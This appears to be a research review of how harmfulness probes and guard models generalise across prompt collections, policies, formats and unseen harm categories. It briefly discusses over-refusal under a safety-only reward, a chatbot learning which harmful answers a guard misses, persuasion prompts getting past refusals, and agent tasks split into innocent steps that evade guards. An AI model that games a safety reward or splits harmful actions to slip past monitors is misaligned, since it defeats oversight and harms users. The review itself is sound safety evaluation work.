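A probe trained on one collection of prompts may fail on another because it learned how the first collection was written. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca's instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% accurate on harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, most of which they classified as harmless.

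One of the two harmful training sets consisted of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist of instructions. A probe that learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on the first test and classify nearly everything in AdvBench as harmless. That would explain why the probes trained on those questions did worst.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model make harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, such as by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the new prompts as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified at least 83% as harmless. Simple classifiers that counted words did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, so a probe's high accuracy on those collections is not evidence that it detects harmfulness.

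Differences in the form of the prompts also make the better results in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* less convincing. Its directions, learned from AdvBench and Alpaca, ranked HarmBench prompts above Alpaca prompts 96% of the time, but AdvBench and HarmBench prompts have a similar form. The directions were even better at separating harmful prompts from the harmless ones in XSTest, which are designed to sound dangerous. Those should have been harder to separate, but most of them are questions, so their form may have made it easier.

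XSTest is a fairer test when both the harmful and the harmless prompts come from it. It pairs "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program, with "How can I kill a person?". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on most of XSTest's prompt types and tested them on the rest. Across four models, the probes had ROC AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. This is good evidence that the direction encodes something about meaning.

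The advantage shrank on a second collection, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer who used such a probe as a filter would block many legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

The direction can also depend on what the model is asked to do. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested whether a direction learned from some collections of malicious prompts worked on another. It transferred well in two models, with ROC AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96, but reached only 0.74 in a third, Gemma. Adding a sentence that asked Gemma to classify the user's message raised this to 0.93. In wider tests, asking a model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without saying what the letters meant, improved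 the ranking about as much as asking it to sort them into "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

### "Harmful" and "should be refused"

Chatbots refuse most harmful requests, so a probe trained on such requests might learn to predict refusal instead of harm. To distinguish the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmless requests that a model refused and harmful ones that it answered, along with requests that it handled correctly.

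They read the embeddings at two places. At the last word of the user's request, the harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the other harmful requests. At the end of the whole input, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they lay closer to the harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern. So the embeddings at the first place mainly reflected harm, and those at the second mainly reflected what the model was about to do. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, likewise found that the parts of a model that produce harmful responses are partly shared across types of harm but separate from its ability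 to recognise harm.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness direction to build a detector. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past one model's refusals, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tested both on plainly worded prompts and limited false alarms to 1%. In that test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the harmful prompts, while Zhao and colleagues' detector caught 58%. Reading harm separately from refusal may therefore help most when someone has disguised a request.

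Neither direction necessarily captures an objection to an output. A chatbot should answer the blind user's harmless question about cooking an egg, but the advice to touch the pan is dangerous. Most of these probes classify requests, so even one that classified every request correctly would miss that advice. To catch it, a developer would have to train a probe on replies, or on requests and replies together, with labels for whether people objected to the request or the reply.

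### Whose judgments the direction reflects

The direction also depends on who labels the examples. In the earlier example of 100 violent outputs, 100 mocking jokes and 100 harmless outputs, members of the mocked group reject both the violence and the jokes. The outputs they reject average (0.5, 0.5) and the ones they accept average (0, 0), so their direction is (0.5, 0.5), and mockery raises the score.

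Most annotators reject only the violence. Under majority labels, the unacceptable examples average (1, 0), and the acceptable ones, which now include the jokes, average (0, 0.5). The direction is (1, −0.5), about 72° from the first. Mockery now lowers the score, so a violent output that also mocks the group scores 0.5 instead of 1. Logistic regression would largely avoid this penalty, but it wouldn't give mockery a positive weight either.

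The studies of harmful prompts couldn't detect such a difference because they used collections with one label per prompt. XSTest's labels record what its creators think a well-designed model should refuse, and OR-Bench's come from its own moderation process. Shah and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful based on the collection it came from. A single direction that fits these labels doesn't show that people who disagree about a joke would share one. The results of *Dealing with Disagreements* suggest that they might not, since its separate heads for each annotator often predicted different labels from the same embedding.

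A language model's training text also determines which differences its embeddings contain, and the labels can only select among those. BERT's training text was mainly English books and Wikipedia, and Schramowski and colleagues attribute the norms they found to the "(unknown) group of people" who produced it. But the researchers chose the verbs, so the moral direction also reflects their choices.

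The moral direction doesn't always match the people surveyed. It scored "eating meat" at −0.6, the same as "stealing", while the students were evenly split (0.0) and the crowdworkers mostly approved (0.8). On "having a gun to defend myself", the moral direction and the students both gave −0.7, while the crowdworkers were evenly split. The overall correlation of nearly 0.8 with both groups doesn't show these differences.

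A developer could test for differences between groups by fitting separate probes to each group's verdicts on the same outputs. The DICES data would allow a small version of this test. The angle between two groups' directions would reveal little, because Tsatsos found that a direction could rotate by as much as 35° between related models with little effect on accuracy. It would be more useful to compare the scores the probes give to conversations on which the groups disagree, such as the one about the lynching tree.

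## Recognising kinds of violation absent from the training data

Once a chatbot is in use, people ask it for things nobody anticipated, and some of its replies are unlike anything annotators have seen. A classifier trained on the annotators' past judgments still scores these replies, so the developer needs to know when to trust the score.

### Degrees of novelty

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on labelled insults, threats and bomb-making instructions. A later case can be new in at least five ways.

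| What is new | Case | What the classifier would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An insult that isn't in the training data | Recognise a familiar kind of violation |
| Wording | A threat written as a poem | Respond to the threat and ignore the form |
| Category | A companion chatbot makes a user feel guilty for logging off | Connect this with violations it knows, or draw on some other knowledge |
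| Policy | A forum for boxing fans decides to allow insults | Change its verdict on the same text |
| Setting | An AI agent deletes a company's files in several innocent-looking steps | Put together evidence that used to arrive in one piece |

A new policy can change the correct label even for text that exactly matches a training example. A classifier that receives only the text gives it the same score on every platform. Moving the threshold makes the classifier stricter or more lenient about everything, so a platform can't use the threshold to allow harsh insults while blocking mild threats.

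Tests often mix these degrees. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained small classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on others. The largest version, trained on AEGIS2.0, had an F1 of 87.5 on new prompts from that collection, 79.0 on prompts from WildGuardMix and 70.0 on ToxicChat. The collections differ in wording, in the harms they contain and in the policies behind their labels, so the drop has no single explanation.

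Also, 10.2% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts were not really new, because they had almost the same words as a training prompt in WildGuardMix once common words such as "the" were ignored.

How well a model handles new wording depends heavily on its training data. Islam and Surdeanu tested the same design on XSTest's harmless questions that sound dangerous. It flagged 22% of them when trained on AEGIS2.0 and 1.6% when trained on WildGuardMix.

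### Two ways to catch a new kind of violation

A classifier may catch a new kind of violation because it resembles an old one. For example, a user says goodnight to a companion chatbot, and it replies that it will suffer all night if she leaves. Nobody has labelled a reply like this. Suppose the classifier represents each text by three features: hostility, pressure on the reader and dangerous instructions. The training data contains equal numbers of threats, insults and bomb recipes, along with harmless texts that score 0 on all three features. Subtracting the harmless average from the unacceptable average gives the features weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 respectively.

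| Text | Hostility | Pressure | Dangerous instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Insult | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bomb recipe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Guilt-inducing goodnight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Fitness app urging a user not to skip a run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chapter copied from a novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the bomb recipe also catches the guilt-inducing reply, because that reply uses pressure, as threats do. The fitness app also uses pressure and gets the same score, so it is wrongly flagged. The copied chapter is a violation too, but it scores 0 because it has nothing in common with the known violations, and labelling more threats wouldn't change that.

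Alternatively, the classifier may have a general notion of harm. A language model has learned from novels, advice columns and arguments about emotional manipulation. If a developer asks it whether the goodnight message would harm the user, it may recognise the manipulation without any labelled examples, and not flag the fitness app. It may also flag the copied chapter if its training text treats such copying as wrong. The partly shared direction for harm in language models' embeddings could reflect such a general notion, though it also partly reflects wording.

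A general notion of harm covers more cases than a list of known violations, but it reflects the text it was learned from. BERT's "moral direction", for example, didn't match people's views on eating meat. If the model learned mostly from stories that present possessiveness as romantic, it might not classify the goodnight message as a violation. An objection common only within a small group probably appears rarely in the training text, so this mechanism is no better than a majority vote at capturing minority judgments.

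Most guard models combine the two mechanisms, because developers fine-tune a general language model on labelled violations. When such a guard flags the goodnight message, its score doesn't show which mechanism was responsible.

### Leaving a category out

Developers usually test a classifier on a new category by leaving a known one out of its training data. For example, they remove every example of fraud, train the classifier on the rest and test it on fraud. They then compare its score with that of a second classifier trained on the full data. The difference estimates how much the fraud labels contributed. Repeating this for each category is called leave-one-category-out testing.

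The main problem with testing a guard model on a category left out of its labelled data is that the underlying model has already read about that category. A guard trained without any labelled requests for help with fraud may still have learned about fraud from thousands of pages of pretraining text. If it passes the test, that model didn't need the fraud labels, but the result doesn't show that judgments about violence and insults taught it to recognise fraud. The result is also weak evidence of how the guard would handle a harm that nobody had described when the developers collected the pretraining text.

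Where the ability to recognise fraud came from matters to anyone who claims that people's judgments about some violations extend to others, though a developer who only wants to block fraud may not care. Testing the underlying model before it receives any safety labels would help identify the source. If it already recognises fraud, the labels for other categories added little. A harder test would use a kind of misuse that first appeared after the model's training text ends, although someone would have to collect new judgments about it.

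Categories also overlap, so removing everything labelled "fraud" from the training data leaves in any scam that an annotator labelled "cyberattack". A classifier that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only violations, so the test should also include harmless texts on the same subject, such as a question about how to report fraud.

### Three topics recognised and one mostly missed

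Islam and Surdeanu ran a version of this test using WildGuardMix, which sorts its unsafe prompts into topics such as cyberattacks and hate speech. They removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data at once and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on every topic. Both classifiers were fairly small, with 86 million weights each.

| Topic | F1 after training on all topics | F1 after removing the four topics |
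|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

They conclude that the classifier learned general signals of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising words from each topic, and they call 62.2 reasonable for a topic absent from its training data.

The copyright result is worse than it looks. Only unsafe prompts have a topic in this dataset, so each topic's test set presumably contains no harmless prompts and a false alarm is impossible. If R is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier catches, then

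F1 = 2R / (1 + R), which gives R = F1 / (2 − F1).

An F1 of 87.3 means that the classifier caught about 77% of the copyright prompts when its training data included copyright labels. Without those labels its F1 was 62.2, which means that it caught about 45%. Both scores are exactly what a set of 31 prompts would give if the classifier caught 24 with the labels and 14 without them. By the same reasoning, the changes for fraud and violence could each come from a single prompt.

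For each of the other three topics, the training data still contained similar topics. After "disinformation campaigns" was removed, there was still a separate topic for causing material harm through misinformation, which is nearly the same thing. After fraud was removed, cyberattacks and requests for private information remained. No remaining topic was as similar to copyright. This is consistent with the idea that the classifier recognised new topics by their resemblance to those in its training data.

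A weak general notion of harm would explain the result equally well. A request for the full text of a novel doesn't mention injury, crime or anger, and the objection to it is about who owns the text. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, partly because the classifier started from a general language model whose training data covered all four topics.

Another test by Islam and Surdeanu gives some idea of how much their classifiers depend on particular words. The classifiers highlight the words that seem unsafe, so the researchers masked the three most suspicious words in each prompt and ran the classifier again. For the version trained and tested on WildGuardMix, F1 fell from 87.1 to 77.0, which supports their claim that the classifier wasn't just matching a few words. But for the version trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, F1 fell from 86.5 to 40.4.

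### Eight image categories that were mostly familiar

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested an image guard on eight categories they describe as absent from its training data: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. The guard received a written definition of each category and four examples described in words. It did about as well as GPT-4o and a larger general-purpose model, and much better than two other specialised guards.

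But the definitions used in training already covered most of these. The category for weapons and substance abuse includes alcohol, drugs and guns, and had 28,162 training images. Bullying falls under the definition of hate, fires under disasters, and injuries under violence. Only gambling and cults have no obvious counterpart. So the guard mostly had to apply new labels to familiar content. That is still useful to a developer who wants to separate alcohol from firearms without retraining, but it's weak evidence that the guard can recognise new kinds of violation.

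The general-purpose models did as well as SafeVision without any of its training, so that training probably preserved an ability the underlying model already had. The two other guards seem to have lost it. Model size also matters. Xu and colleagues report that a smaller version of SafeVision kept using its original categories even when they gave it new definitions. The larger version improved with up to four written examples, then got worse as they added more.

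### One image under five policies

Public safety tests define violations differently, so a guard model that follows one test's policy can fail another. Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard addresses this with a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". Controversial prompts count as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Qwen (2025) reports that the largest version had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation test.

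The two modes clearly help, but a developer with a new policy would need some labelled examples to find out which one works better. Qwen's headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode scored better on each test. The modes also change only how strict the guard is. A platform that allows nudity but bans political campaigning needs a different order of severity, which neither mode provides.

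The name "controversial" is also a little misleading. Qwen trained models on the same data with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, making some strict and others lenient, and labelled an example "controversial" when their classifications conflicted. These examples are near the boundary between safe and unsafe for these models, but people may agree completely about them. People may also disagree strongly about an example that both strict and lenient models classify as safe.

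Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested changes of policy more directly in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They made a copy of each of 62 unsafe images and edited out only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators then labelled all the images under five written policies. The share of images labelled unsafe rises from none under Policy 1, which permits everything, to 59% under Policy 5, which forbids even a picture of a kiss.

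The researchers took a model that accepts images and text, trained it under one policy, and tested it under all five. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. The table shows accuracy for Policy 1, where no images are unsafe, and F1 for the other four.

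| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on Policy 1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on Policy 1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on Policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on Policy 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

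The model fine-tuned on Policy 1 labelled every image safe under every policy. Every training example had the same label, so the model could classify them all correctly without using the image or the policy.

Reinforcement learning seems to have avoided this, and Piao and colleagues recommend it partly because it generalises better. But here, after training on a policy that permits everything, the model still flagged half the images under that policy. It kept its scores on the other four policies because it had learned very little from the training.

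Training on Policy 5 had different results. Fine-tuning raised the score on that policy from 70.3 to 84.4, while the average over the four other policies fell only from 44.1 to 43.5. In the table, scores under the two most permissive policies fell by 6.8 and 1.4 points, though Piao and colleagues describe these drops as severe. Reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning on Policy 5 and slightly worse on the average of the other four. The collapse under Policy 1 therefore illustrates the risk of training on a single answer more than any general difference between the two methods.

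Reinforcement learning did help with a separate collection of unsafe images, raising the model's F1 from 41.7 to 62.4. A guard fine-tuned on the same training data reached only 43.6. Following an unfamiliar policy was harder. Piao and colleagues' best model averaged 49.4 across all five policies after reinforcement learning on edited pairs of images, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model.

### From single messages to whole tasks

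A guard model that detects harm well in single messages may miss the same harm in a longer record. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models missed most harmful tasks for AI agents when judging them from their separate steps, because each step looked harmless by itself.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tried to make a guard less dependent on the format. They took 1,000 labelled safety cases from public datasets and had a language model rewrite them as longer conversations and as records of one or more agents at work. A request to leak private data might become an action buried in one of these records. They then trained a small version of Qwen3Guard to give different versions of the same case similar embeddings. For an embedding z_i and another version of the same case, z_p, the penalty is

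−log [exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i·z_a / τ)],

where the sum covers the other examples in the batch that serve as comparisons, including z_p, and τ sets how sharply the penalty reacts to differences. The penalty is small when the two versions are much closer to each other than to unrelated cases. If it works, a verdict learned from a single message carries over to a record of an agent's actions.

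On three tests with unfamiliar formats or policies, F1 rose by 56.6, 60.5 and 18.3 points, with the smallest gain on DynaBench, which uses policies written by users. Scores on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed. Because F1 cannot exceed 100, the original guard must have scored below 44 on the other two tests. It may have flagged very little, and a guard that flags everything has an F1 of 67 if half the cases are unsafe. Some of the improvement could therefore come from flagging more cases in unfamiliar formats, whether or not they are unsafe. The harms also came from existing datasets, so the experiment shows transfer between settings but not to new kinds of harm.

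Unfamiliar formats also make a guard's confidence unreliable. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard they tested had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) above 30 percentage points on at least one of the three tests.

### A guard as a reward model

When a developer uses a guard's verdicts to train a chatbot, the guard's blind spots can affect the chatbot's behaviour. Qwen tried this with a small chatbot and two kinds of reward, the first of which depended only on whether Qwen3Guard considered the reply safe. With that reward, the chatbot's refusal rate when answering without a reasoning step rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, and nearly all its replies were safe. Such a chatbot would also refuse most requests involving new kinds of harm, but only because it refuses almost everything.

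The second reward also penalised refusals and gave credit for helpfulness, and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard, another safety classifier, rated 98.1% of the replies safe, but a large language model rated only 86.5% safe. At least 11.6% of the replies therefore passed WildGuard but not the language model. The chatbot can no longer avoid a penalty by refusing, so it has to learn which answers the guard accepts. If the guard doesn't detect guilt-inducing messages, the safety part of the reward won't discourage them, and the helpfulness part may favour those that sound affectionate.

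Qwen's test can't show whether this happens, because its prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. A better test would remove one kind of harm from the reward model's training data, train a chatbot with that reward model, and have people judge whether the chatbot produces more of that harm than before. Pretraining would still be a confound for both the reward model and the chatbot.

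### Models that take the policy as input

Another approach is to give the model a written policy with each output, instead of building the policy into the weights. The model checks the output against the policy, and the developer can change the policy by editing the text.

In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues built a small system of this kind, called ModQ, for online communities that write their own rules. They trained it on comments from Reddit and from Lemmy, a similar but decentralised platform. One version scores a comment against each of the community's rules and selects the highest-scoring rule. Another version marks the relevant passage in the full list of rules. While training this version, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and sometimes deleted one, so that the model couldn't succeed by learning which rule number was usually correct.

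To test ModQ on unfamiliar rules, the researchers held out 20 communities and, separately, 20 rules. Its scores fell in both tests but stayed above those of two earlier systems in nearly every category. This is encouraging, particularly for a model small enough for volunteers to run. However, each held-out "rule" was one rule in one community. If the researchers held out "be civil" from a forum about films, the training data could still contain "be civil" from a forum about politics. The test probably measures how well ModQ handles new wordings and new communities more than how well it handles rules against something no other community forbids.

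Larger models can take more elaborate policies. Pham and colleagues describe DynaGuard as a guard trained for user-defined policies, though they found that such specialised guards did poorly outside their training format. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes the developer's policy as input and reasons about it before giving a verdict.

A model can be given a policy and still fail to apply it. One of Piao and colleagues' policies explicitly allowed guns in museum displays, but QwenGuard, a guard model fine-tuned on a fixed set of rules, marked a photograph of an antique revolver in such a display as unsafe on the grounds that firearms violate the policy. One-sided rules have the same difficulty with exceptions.

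Xu and colleagues trained SafeVision to depend on the policy by sometimes deleting the definition of the category an image belonged to. SafeVision then had to decline to assign that category, however obvious it seemed. Leaving these examples out of a small training run reduced accuracy on the main test only from 80.0% to 78.5%, but that test used the familiar categories, where a model can do well without reading the policy. Reversing the policy is a more revealing test. In one example, Xu and colleagues gave SafeVision and two general models a nude artwork, first with an instruction to treat such art as adult content and then with one to treat it as normal. Only SafeVision changed its verdict.

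### What these models still take from past judgments

A written policy replaces the list of forbidden categories, but the model still has to interpret its wording. "No harassment", for example, doesn't specify how many unwanted messages amount to harassment. ModQ learned to make these judgments from 19,016 comments that Lemmy moderators had removed and 21,518 that they had left alone, so it applies those moderators' standard of harassment. If they tended to overlook remarks about disabled people, those remarks entered the training data as safe comments, and ModQ will tend to miss similar remarks in any new community that adopts it.

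Samory and colleagues could use a removed comment only if the moderator had given a reason that matched a written rule, and they excluded comments that moderators later restored. These choices make the labels cleaner, but they also exclude some of the cases in which moderators removed a comment for something their rules didn't cover. ModQ's most common mistake was to predict that a comment was safe, especially for vague rules.

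General models have defaults that can override a written policy. Before any safety training, Piao and colleagues' model flagged more than half of the images under the policy that permits everything, apparently because its earlier training influenced it more than the policy it was given. A developer whose policy resembles common practice may never notice this. But a developer who writes an unusual policy, perhaps to cover a minority's objection that common practice omits, needs the model to follow the text in the cases where its defaults are strongest.

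### Objections nobody has put into words

Whether a written rule can convey an objection that nobody has yet expressed depends on whether the case or the reason for objecting is new. The advice to a blind user to touch a hot pan was a new case with an old reason. The rule "Do not give advice that could injure the user" covers it, even if its author never thought about blindness or cooking, as long as the model works out that the pan will burn her hand.

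The reply that pities a disabled user is harder to judge. A policy might forbid "demeaning" people with disabilities, but people disagree about whether pity is demeaning. A model given the policy will still produce an answer. The developer may assume that the answer follows from the rule, but it depends on whatever notion of pity the model acquired from its training text.

The guilt-inducing goodnight message falls somewhere between these. A policy written before companion chatbots existed might ban threats and dangerous advice but not this message. A broader ban on emotional manipulation would probably cover it, but broad rules leave more to the model's judgment, so the developer has less control over what they mean. A narrower rule, such as "do not make users feel responsible for the chatbot's feelings", is easier to apply consistently, but someone has to notice the problem before writing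 it.

If only a small group is familiar with a reason for objecting to an output, the people who write the policy may not know about it. Automatic policy updates don't solve this. While training SafeVision, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o look at the images that the guard misclassified and extend the policy when an image didn't fit any existing definition. But an image counts as misclassified only if the guard's answer differs from its label, and a set of AI models had already agreed on those labels, so an objection that isn't reflected in the labels can't trigger an update.

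The clearest advantage of a model that reads its policy is that people can start a new rule by objecting in their own words, if the developer lets them. A single well-explained complaint can become a rule the same day, whereas an ordinary classifier would need many labelled examples, and its annotators might outvote most of them. Samory and colleagues suggest that communities could use ModQ to try out a proposed rule before adopting it. The community could run the rule on old comments to see which ones it would have removed. Members who object to the selection can then reword the rule, although ModQ's predictions will still reflect how moderators enforced earlier rules.
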